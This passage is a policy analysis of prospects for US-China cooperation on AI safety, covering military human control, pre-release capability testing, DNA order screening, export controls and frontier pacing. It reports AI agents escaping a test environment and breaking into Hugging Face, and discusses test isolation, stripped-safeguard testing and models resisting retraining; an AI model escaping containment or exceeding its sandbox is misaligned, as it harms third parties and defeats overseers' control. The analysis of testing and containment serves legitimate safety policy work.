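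The word "major" could refer to the size of an operation, the weapon, the target or the consequences. A definition based on size would exclude a single drone that sinks a patrol boat near Taiwan, although that could start a war. It might also exclude a cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity, which may involve no soldiers. A definition could also be too broad. Automatic guns on warships have to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot, and neither navy would give them up, so a workable definition has to allow for them.

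A short list of actions that require a human decision would be clearer than an adjective describing human control. The two governments could list any use of nuclear weapons, any attack on nuclear command systems, any first shot at the other country's forces, and any cyberattack on the other country's power or water supply. The list would not cover defensive guns or most actions taken once a battle has begun. The cyberattack rule would be the hardest to agree on, because both countries want to keep their cyber operations secret.

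The word "involved" is just as vague. A person might approve each target, monitor the system and be able to stop it, or only switch it on. Even someone who approves each target may not exercise real control. An officer who has to approve 200 targets in an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is too little time to check whether a building is a barracks or a school.

The American and Chinese positions both leave a lot of room for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on them requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not always mean that a person approves each attack. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, China listed five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, including that no human intervenes at any point while it carries out its task and that nobody can stop it once it has started. A drone that chooses its own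 targets but can be switched off would lack the second of these two characteristics. Both governments could therefore endorse "human involvement" without changing their weapons.

### Whether either side could check

Neither government can tell from outside whether a person approved an attack. A drone that needs permission to attack looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can quickly turn one into the other. Inspectors would need access to the code and the chain of command, which both militaries would be most reluctant to show a rival. Records of a particular strike would reveal less, but the country that produced them could alter them before sharing them.

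A promise of human control can hold without inspection if each country has its own reasons to keep it. Generals do not want a machine to start a war they haven't ordered, and the Chinese Communist Party has always insisted on controlling the army. These reasons are strong in peacetime. But once fighting starts, if one side's drones react in a second and the other's wait half a minute for an officer's approval, the slower side will want to stop requiring approval. It will also suspect that its opponent has already done so.

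The best available step is for each government to publish its own rule and explain it to the other's officers. They could do this in existing military talks. According to the White House, by the time of the Lima meeting the two countries had resumed defence policy talks, naval meetings on maritime safety, and contacts between regional commanders. Officers at those meetings could work through specific cases, such as an unmanned boat approaching a warship. After Shenzhen, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times (2026) that working teams should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. He was talking about the relationship in general, and on military AI they would first have to write the understanding down.

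### What a test before release involves

The evidence for a testing exchange is one sentence in Bessent's speech of 10 November. He said the two sides "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times. He said they had agreed to set up the alert channel, so he probably chose the weaker word "expect" deliberately. China has not publicly confirmed the plan, and neither government mentioned testing in its published results from September.

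Testers use dangerous-capability tests to find out what a model could help someone do, whether or not the developer intends to allow it. They begin with a specific threat, such as a person with basic biology training who wants to make a known pathogen. They divide the work that person would have to do into stages and write tasks for the difficult ones. For biology, the tasks may be questions about why an experiment failed, with answers that experts have checked. For hacking, testers usually build a practice network and see how far the model gets.

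They then try to get the best performance out of the model. They may use a version that does not refuse requests, give it software tools and let it try many times, because criminals will also make repeated attempts. Next they compare the result with what people can do without the model, such as with only an internet search. If 10 out of 100 novices complete a stage with a search engine and 25 out of 100 do so with the model, the model has added 15 percentage points. A separate test measures how easily a user can get around the safeguards in the public version. Finally, someone compares the results with a threshold and decides whether to release the model.

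Two honest laboratories can get very different results from the same model. Suppose it solves a hacking task in 5% of attempts. A laboratory that allows one attempt reports a 5% success rate. Another that allows 20 attempts and counts any success finds, if the attempts are independent, a rate of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An American official who read the first figure in a Chinese report and the second in an American one would wrongly conclude that the American model was far more dangerous. The two governments could prevent this by agreeing that every report should include the number of attempts, the tools, the model version and the comparison group.

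### Which parts the two governments could share

Bucknall and colleagues rated evaluations as riskier to share than written protocols, but tests contain both, so the table separates the parts of a test.

| Part of the test | Safe to share? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting format | Yes | It describes how a test works without giving the answers |
| Rules for isolating a model during a test | Yes | An escape could harm either country |
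| Harmless practice tasks | Mostly | They show whether both sides measure alike, but developers could train on them |
| Techniques for getting the best from a model | With care | They also make products more useful |
| Hazardous questions and answers | No | They could help a weapon-maker and would reveal what officials know |
| Weights of an unreleased model | No | The receiver could copy and use the model |

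The rules for isolating a model have become more important since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. A badly isolated hacking test can cause the kind of cross-border incident that the alert channel is for. TC260's Framework 3.0 describes similar escapes, and a senior CAC official has warned about them. A shared checklist could cover which outside connections a test system may have, who watches it, and how quickly staff can shut it down. It would contain nothing about weapons and would not help either country build a better model.

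Little beyond this can be shared safely. Officials could not compare their tests for biological knowledge question by question, so each country would have to trust that the other's questions were hard enough. Some of the most important American tests also cannot be shared, because Trump's June 2026 order made the benchmarking of models' cyber capabilities classified.

### Joint tests and Chinese practice

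No joint AI test by the American and Chinese governments is publicly known. The United States helped found an international network of government testing bodies in 2024, and its members have tested models together, but China was not a founding member. American and British testers had no Chinese partner when they examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026, and neither did CAISI when it evaluated other Chinese models.

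US and Chinese companies have been slightly more connected than their governments. China stayed out of the governments' statement at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the companies' pledges there. The companies promised to assess severe risks before releasing a model and to set thresholds they would not cross. The pledges gave both sides a common description of what a developer ought to test, although Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still released GLM-5.2 with the gaps in its safeguards that CAISI found.

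In 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested models for dangerous capabilities much as American developers do, but no developer had to pass those tests. The required checks on public chatbots mainly covered forbidden content, so a chatbot could pass by refusing to answer, even if its model contained extensive knowledge of pathogens.

By late 2026, Chinese officials were asking for much more, but one at a CAC technical centre said the country still lacked some of the necessary tests. China's concerns about dangerous capabilities had moved closer to America's faster than it had built the tests for them. Beijing therefore has a practical reason to want to exchange testing methods, but Washington has a reason to hesitate, because China could learn more from the exchange than the United States would.

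A small exercise could show whether an exchange is worthwhile. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could each run the same harmless tasks on the same old open-weight model and compare their scores. If one got 40% and the other 25%, they would check whether differences in the tools, the number of attempts or the marking explained the gap. Neither would have to reveal anything about its newest models. CAISI has already done half of this by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results.

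Checking compliance would be much harder with new models. Each government could download the other country's open-weight models and repeat the tests itself, but it could not do this with closed models before their release and would have to take the developer's word. Since the leading American models are closed and many leading Chinese ones are open, American testers can check far more than Chinese testers can. Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return, such as supervised access to an American model, but Washington would probably refuse.

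The exchange could also break down over what the tests are for. CAISI looks for dangers, but it also measures how far China is behind and whether Chinese models repeat propaganda. A Chinese laboratory that explained its methods to CAISI might see them used in the next report on China's weaknesses. An exchange would be easier to keep going if it covered only a few named dangers and left out rankings and political content.

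### Biological weapons and orders for DNA

Misuse by criminals and terrorists looks like the easiest area for cooperation, because neither government wants them to succeed. Biological weapons are the strongest case, since a pathogen released in one country could spread to the other within days, and neither government can protect its people just by being careful at home.

Even with AI advice, someone who wants to build a virus from published genetic data needs the DNA, which most laboratories order from specialised companies. In nucleic acid synthesis screening, a company compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. If an order matches part of a dangerous virus, staff ask what it is for and refuse to fill it without a satisfactory answer. The check works whether the customer got the plan from a textbook, a colleague or a chatbot developed in any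 country.

Screening needs cooperation because customers can shop around. Suppose three companies in different countries each catch a dangerous order 90% of the time, independently of one another. A buyer who tries all three has a chance of getting past at least one of

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

If a company that refused an order warned the others, and they then refused the same buyer, the buyer would succeed only if the first company it approached missed the order, which happens 10% of the time. A warning system would therefore cut the risk in this example by more than half, even if no company improved its screening.

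Actual screening has been much worse than 90%. For *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. AI can make screening harder still, because some models design proteins that work like a known toxin but have a different sequence. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* that screening software missed many such designs. After the software makers improved it, about 3% of the designs most likely to work still got through.

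American and Chinese specialists have some common ground on biosecurity. Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University worked on the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a 2021 code of conduct for scientists. An industry group for screening DNA orders includes DNA manufacturers in both countries. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed that institutions with federal research money buy only from companies that screen properly, and that those companies share information about suspicious customers. The plan did not propose sharing with China, but the two countries could exchange the same kind of information.

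The governments could exchange screening standards, the results of test orders and warnings about refused buyers. The standards reveal very little. Warnings would contain customers' names and research plans, so companies would worry about trade secrets, and Chinese data laws might restrict what they could send abroad. The most sensitive item is the list of what makes a sequence dangerous. The names of known pathogens are public, but a detailed list of which changes make them more dangerous would help an attacker.

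Compliance is unusually easy to check. An independent body could place disguised orders with companies in both countries, as Edison and colleagues did, and tell each government how many of them its companies had missed. Inspectors would not need to enter a laboratory or see a model. Both governments would have to approve the tests in advance so that nobody mistook them for a real plot.

The arrangement would not cover DNA that some laboratories make on their own desktop machines, because no company receives an order to check. It would also do nothing about a state's own weapons programme. As a measure against groups without state backing, though, it meets all five conditions for joint action at a modest cost.

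### Cybercrime and who counts as a third party

The two governments already work together against some criminals. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that cooperation on drugs and on telephone and online fraud had yielded positive results. The White House reported that before the Lima meeting, China had placed 55 dangerous drugs and chemical ingredients under control, closed online platforms that sold the ingredients, and made arrests.

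Cooperation could naturally extend to fraud committed with AI. Criminals in one country can use cloned voices and fake video calls to steal from people in the other, and police in both countries want to catch them. The governments could exchange descriptions of the criminals' methods and the phone numbers, accounts and payment routes they use. Doing so would reveal little about either government's own AI, and each could see whether the other shut down the accounts and made arrests.

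The drug talks also show how easily an unrelated dispute can stop such work. China suspended them in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and resumed them only after Biden and Xi met in late 2023. Neither government had become less worried about drugs. Police cooperation on AI could be interrupted in the same way.

Hacking is a poorer candidate than fraud because the two governments often disagree about whether a hacker is a criminal or an agent of the state. At the same Lima meeting, Biden complained about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure. In 2025, US prosecutors charged employees of a Chinese company, i-Soon, with breaking into networks, sometimes on the orders of Chinese security agencies and sometimes on their own initiative to sell what they stole. Beijing denies such accusations and makes similar ones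 against American intelligence agencies. If Washington sent China the evidence in a case like i-Soon's, it might reveal to the officials who ordered the hacking how US investigators had detected it.

Bessent's accusation about Chinese AI has the same problem. According to AsiaOne, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that are being used in cyberattacks. The article does not identify the model, victim or attacker. China could be a partner against ordinary criminals who had downloaded a model, since they could also attack Chinese companies, but not against attackers working for the Chinese state. Bessent's remedy does not require Chinese help in either case.

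Attackers have used American models too. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic could see the activity and close the accounts because the attackers were using a closed model on its servers. China's minister of state security has named two American models as cyber threats. Each government therefore has examples of the other country's technology being misused, but when a government may be behind an attack, presenting evidence about it amounts to accusing that government.

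An exchange of information is more likely to work if it starts with software flaws instead of attackers. If an AI system finds a flaw in a program that both American and Chinese hospitals use, both countries are safer once the maker fixes it. A report to the maker need not name who exploited the flaw. However, intelligence services on both sides keep some flaws secret for their own operations, and they would probably withhold the most valuable ones.

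### The dispute over open-weight models

Cooperation against misuse by third parties is hardest when models are released with open weights. A developer can cut off a criminal who uses its closed model, but it has no record of a criminal who runs its open-weight model on a private computer. Retraining an open-weight model to stop refusing requests often costs a small fraction of what it cost to build the model.

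Beijing has good reasons for generally supporting open release. Free models spread Chinese technology abroad, attract outside programmers and help Chinese companies compete with richer American rivals. Open models also let universities and small companies inspect what they use, which is why many American researchers support them. The White House supports them too, so the two governments' dispute is over whose models are dangerous and who should pay to make them safer.

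A common limit on open release would hurt China more than the United States. Leading American companies could keep selling access to closed models, while many of their Chinese competitors would lose their main way of reaching foreign users. Chinese officials could easily see an American proposal for such a limit as another attempt to hold China back, especially after Bessent linked "dangerous" Chinese models to the need for an American lead. Washington would have a stronger case if it accepted the same limit for American open models.

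Short of a ban, both countries could, for example, ask developers to remove the most dangerous material before training, as TC260 already recommends. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data of fairly small models, then tried to teach it back. The filtering did little harm to the models' general ability, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, far more than models with ordinary safeguards. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt, so filtering gives less protection against a user who already has the relevant documents. The experiment also does not show whether filtering works as well on the largest models.

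Alternatively, each government could require its developers to test, before release, whether an open-weight model can help with biological weapons or serious hacking once testers have removed its safeguards. Developers could still release the weights of a model that passed. If a model failed, the developer could retrain it on filtered data or offer it only as a service on the developer's own servers. The governments would need to exchange only the threshold, the reporting format and the result.

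Compliance would be easier to check than for any other rule on frontier models. Once a developer published a model's weights, testers in the other country could download them and look for what the developer had missed. The check would come too late to recall that model, but a government that repeatedly approved dangerous models could not hide it for long. Agreeing on the threshold would be much harder. Kimi K3, one of China's best models, can already attack small and weakly defended businesses with a person directing it, so a strict limit on hacking ability might have blocked its release. A limit on biological weapons capability would probably block fewer useful products, and both governments have more to fear from the harm it would prevent.

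## What export controls and rivalry do to cooperation

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, which Chinese developers use to train open-weight models, in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Any American proposal to make AI safer, including one to limit open-weight models, would therefore come from a government that is also trying to keep China's computing power behind its own. How much this damages cooperation depends on what the controls do and on how Beijing reacted to earlier ones.

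### Which chips China may buy

BIS scores each chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the figures it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit figures, so its score is

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

A data-centre chip generally needs a US licence for export to China if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse applications for these licences. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS still presumes refusal for chips that reach either limit.

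| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Policy for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed refusal |

These scores follow from the makers' published specifications. The AMD chip falls less than half a per cent below the limit, so officials probably set the limit with that chip in mind.

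An exporter applying to sell H200 chips to China must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders. Its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen everyone who uses the chips, including over the internet, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. BIS and other agencies then decide whether to approve the application. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, so they enter the United States for testing and face a 25% import duty. Trump proclaimed the duty a day before the rule took effect, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

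By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips of this class to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. The figures come from a House committee report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, although the Pentagon has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

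In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong despite US approvals, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. This is partly because Beijing restricts H200 imports to make Chinese companies buy domestic chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November for permission to enter the mainland.

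That number is doubtful. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be $4,000 per chip, and the chips normally cost tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales in other quarters or the count is too high. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, without explaining why.

### Renting computing power abroad

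A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent time on it. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS did not specify whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia that sold computing time to a Chinese customer, and many companies assumed such data centres were not covered. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

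The rule of 16 November 2026 targets this trade by requiring a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Only about 330 of the faster B200s would reach the limit. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, so the limit is far below what a leading Chinese laboratory would want to rent.

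Suppose a Malaysian data centre installed 2,000 B200s last year for a local bank and now wants to rent them to a Chinese AI company. The chips have a combined TPP of 72 million, six times the limit. They are already in Malaysia, but BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs a licence before the Chinese company can log in. A data centre that already had such customers has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Chip suppliers have to find out who owns a data centre's customers, and The National Law Review notes that BIS will treat a data centre's failure to provide enough information as a warning sign.

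Under the rule, BIS will judge applications case by case, and it exempts computing power used only for systems that recommend products or content. It has also imposed a separate licence requirement on advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks middlemen there are more likely to pass the chips on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to this list.

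The legal basis for restricting rented computing power is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power. BIS also supported a bill that would give it this authority, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule covered rented computing power all along. A data centre operator could challenge that interpretation in court, so Beijing cannot be sure that the restriction will last.

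### The stated purpose and China's response

The American government has given several reasons for the controls. In 2023 BIS described the chips as "critical for military advantage". In the January 2026 rule it cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and said the conditions on H200 sales should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. According to BIS, Kessler defended those sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In its November announcement, BIS (2026) gave the narrower purpose of stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

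John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, was blunter. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called China "our foremost enemy" and said the rule would help protect America's lead in the AI race. He does not speak for the administration, but Chinese officials read such statements too.

The November announcement does not mention accidents, misuse by terrorists or loss of control. The rule also abolished a Biden-era control, never enforced, on exporting the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. If the main aim had been to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, officials would have had good reason to keep that control. The official case for the chip rule is about military power and the American lead, though slowing a rival might also reduce danger.

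China's commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it unreasonably suppressed China's high-tech industries, Global Times reported. The commerce ministry asked for consultation and threatened countermeasures only if the United States persisted. In the statements quoted, neither ministry threatened to leave the AI dialogue.

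### The case that containment undermines cooperation

On this view, American controls lead Beijing to treat every safety proposal as another attempt to hold China back. A test that a model must pass before release protects the public, but it also delays the release. If the country proposing the test has just cut off its rival's computing power, the rival has good reason to suspect that the test is meant to cause that delay.

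Official Chinese texts support this reading. TC260 lists technology restrictions among the risks of AI, and both ministries said the November rule ran counter to what the leaders had agreed. The subjects are also hard to separate because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, where China intends to handle the follow-up too, according to Global Times. He Lifeng therefore deals with the people responsible for chips and the people responsible for AI incidents in one negotiation. The Straits Times suggested that the dispute over chips might now affect the discussion of safety.

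The argument is strongest for measures that could slow China down, such as limits on open-weight models or training compute. It is weak for an alert channel, because warnings about a runaway AI agent don't delay either country's model development, and Beijing can want them even if it completely distrusts American motives.

Beijing's policy on the H200 also complicates the argument. The government has left H200s in a Hong Kong warehouse, which it would not do if it were desperate for American chips. It may still want to be free to rent faster chips abroad while its own industry catches up. It also has reason to protest controls even on chips it would not buy, since protests may discourage the next rule.

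### The case that the two can be kept apart

After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said that competition had "nothing to do with" the understanding that a human should be involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne. Neither country gains economically when the other's generals stay in charge of its missiles, so a new chip rule does not change the value of that understanding.

Beijing took a similar approach in Shenzhen. Its account of the meeting called for coordination on AI safety but did not mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told the newspaper that the omission was not surprising, because Beijing was emphasising the broad direction of the relationship. He Weiwen, a Chinese trade specialist quoted in Global Times, wanted the United States to address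 the "negative factors" it had introduced, but he too spoke of managing the dispute.

Bessent did not fully separate the subjects himself. He presented the American lead as a safety measure when he called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and a Chinese listener could reasonably conclude that Washington will describe any restriction on China the same way. Keeping the subjects separate works for a promise about who orders an attack, but it would not work for a rule about how powerful a model may become.

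### The case that a secure lead helps

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve AI talks, according to The Straits Times. A leader who feels safe worries less about relative gains. If the United States were two years ahead, it could explain how it isolates a model during a test without much fear of helping China overtake it. Supporters of chip controls can therefore argue that the controls make cooperation easier by protecting the lead.

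By contrast, Chris McGuire thinks China's belief that it can catch up leaves little room for more than the September results, VOA reports. Both he and Chan could be right, since Chan is explaining why an American president feels able to talk and McGuire is explaining why a Chinese government would not agree to much. In that case, the US lead is large enough for the two countries to hold meetings, but too small for them to agree on limits.

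Trump's confidence made him willing to talk but not to slow down. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he remained reluctant to add guardrails even as he agreed to the alert channel.

The size of the US lead explains little about how cooperation has gone so far. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months over a period that includes both the talks that stalled in 2024 and the dialogue that began in 2026. Nuclear history doesn't support the idea that a secure lead helps cooperation either. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the plan would have left it without a bomb while the Americans kept theirs until the system was running. The two countries agreed to limit their long-range missiles only in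 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up.

A lead also creates a grievance if one side obtains it by restricting the other. A Chinese laboratory has reason to blame Washington if it falls behind because US restrictions took away its rented chips in Malaysia, but not if it falls behind because its researchers made mistakes.

### What happened in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week after the US Commerce Department revoked licences that had let American companies sell certain chips to Huawei. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side.

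In separate accounts of the discussion, the White House said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and Beijing said its delegation had taken a stern position on American restrictions and pressure in AI. Both called the discussion constructive, but they announced no joint measure and no date for another meeting.

No second round followed, although China's account of talks with Jake Sullivan in Beijing in August 2024 still listed one among the plans. Several explanations are plausible. The Americans came to the first meeting to discuss dangerous uses of AI, while the Chinese also wanted to discuss chips. American officials reportedly found that China had sent too many diplomats and too few technical experts. The American election was also approaching, and Trump did not take up the subject until 2026.

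The Geneva talks are the best evidence that containment weakens cooperation, because the two governments spent part of their only session on chips. But the evidence is weak, because the change of administration alone could explain why the talks stopped. And although no second round was expected by November 2024, Biden and Xi still issued the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons that month.

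### Talks that Beijing suspended, and talks that continued

China has broken off talks on shared dangers before. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, Beijing suspended climate talks, the drug talks already described and several military channels. In July 2024 it suspended talks on arms control and nuclear non-proliferation after only one round, because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. The table compares these decisions with Beijing's responses to five American export controls.

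| Date | American action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Pelosi visits Taiwan | Beijing suspends climate talks |
| October 2022 | First broad chip controls | Biden and Xi meet five weeks later and restart the climate talks |
| October 2023 | Tighter chip controls | Biden and Xi meet four weeks later and agree to hold AI talks |
| May 2024 | Commerce revokes Huawei licences | The Geneva talks go ahead a week later |
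| July 2024 | Arms sales to Taiwan | Beijing suspends arms-control talks |
| September 2025 | Commerce extends its trade blacklist to subsidiaries | Beijing tightens controls on rare earths; Trump and Xi meet a month later and both sides suspend their measures |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | The Shenzhen meeting goes ahead three days later |

Beijing suspended talks because of disputes over Taiwan. When the US imposed export controls, Beijing protested and sometimes retaliated in trade, but it kept meeting. Even after the October 2022 controls, the harshest China had faced, it restarted the climate talks within weeks. This suggests that technology restrictions and cooperation can coexist, although an AI dialogue would probably not survive a crisis over Taiwan.

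Beijing suspended talks that Washington wanted in order to put pressure on it, even though Beijing was still worried about climate change and nuclear war. It could suspend the alert channel for the same reason, and the more Washington values the channel, the more pressure a suspension could apply.

Seven events cannot show much more. Suppose each new export control really had a 30% chance of making Beijing break off talks. The chance that five in a row would pass without a break is

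0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

so the record is compatible with a serious risk. The events are not independent either. Most of the leaders' meetings took place at autumn summits whose dates other countries had fixed, and American officials may hold back a rule that they expect to wreck a meeting. A list of suspended talks also leaves out proposals that neither side made because relations were bad.

The Shenzhen meeting is a weaker test than its timing suggests. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on the day of the meeting, so Beijing went ahead although its objections had failed. But China was hosting the wider summit, and cancelling would have embarrassed Xi in front of the region's leaders. The technical round of the AI dialogue, which needed no ceremony, remains unconfirmed. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The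 Straits Times that a key test of the summits would be whether they led to working arrangements.

Xi may also have kept talking because of the chip dispute. If Beijing hopes to persuade Trump to relax the controls, as Alicia Garcia Herrero suggests, it has a reason to cooperate on AI while that hope lasts. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the deadline for existing data centres comes five weeks later. If cooperation continued after both dates without any American concession, that would be better evidence that it is separate from the chip dispute.

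### Slowing the frontier

Measures to slow or pace the development of the most capable models are the hardest case for cooperation because they necessarily affect the size or duration of the American lead, whereas an alert channel can leave it unchanged.

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and both countries normally advance at the same speed. The table shows what four possible rules would do to that lead.

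| Rule | Effect on the American lead | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| Both work at half speed | China now needs 16 months to reach today's American level | China |
| Both stop where they are | The lead becomes permanent | China |
| Neither may go beyond today's American level | The lead disappears after eight months | The United States |
| Only the United States works at half speed, for six months | The lead shrinks to five months | The United States |

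A rule tied to danger instead of speed would be sensible, and most safety researchers would prefer it to an arbitrary date, but it would also burden the leading country more than its rival. If every developer had to stop when a model could help novices build a biological weapon, the leader would probably reach that point first and have to wait while its rival caught up.

American company leaders disagreed about pacing AI development in 2026. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and finally cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry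 did not need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

Trump rejected the idea. Later in September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press. The White House accord he signed three days later covers audits and internal controls but sets no limit on speed.

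Beijing has not endorsed a slowdown either. In Framework 3.0, TC260 warns that AI's speed may outrun human control, which is the closest an official Chinese text comes to the companies' concern. But Tom's Hardware reports that China suspects others could use a joint slowdown to hamper Chinese AI.

Amodei's record gives Chinese officials a reason for that suspicion. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he argued for strong chip controls to keep China from catching up. From an American point of view, his two positions are consistent, because a company whose nearest Chinese competitor is eight months behind can spend several months on extra safety work without losing first place, and chip controls protect that margin. From Beijing's point of view, the plan requires China to stay behind so that American companies have time for safety work.

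Relaxing the chip controls in return for a Chinese promise to accept a limit on frontier models would give Beijing something for its restraint, but the chips would also make it easier for China to break the promise in secret and catch up quickly. In Gan's model of a pause, too, a follower with more computing power needs much closer monitoring. Washington would give up chips now for a promise it could not yet check, and Beijing would accept inspectors in return for chips that a later American president could cut off again.

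A single company can pause briefly without such a bargain. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Even a complete stop of that length would use up only about 6% of an eight-month lead. A company can pause several times like this to repair a known fault without losing its lead, but if the repair took a year, its Chinese competitors would have time to overtake it.
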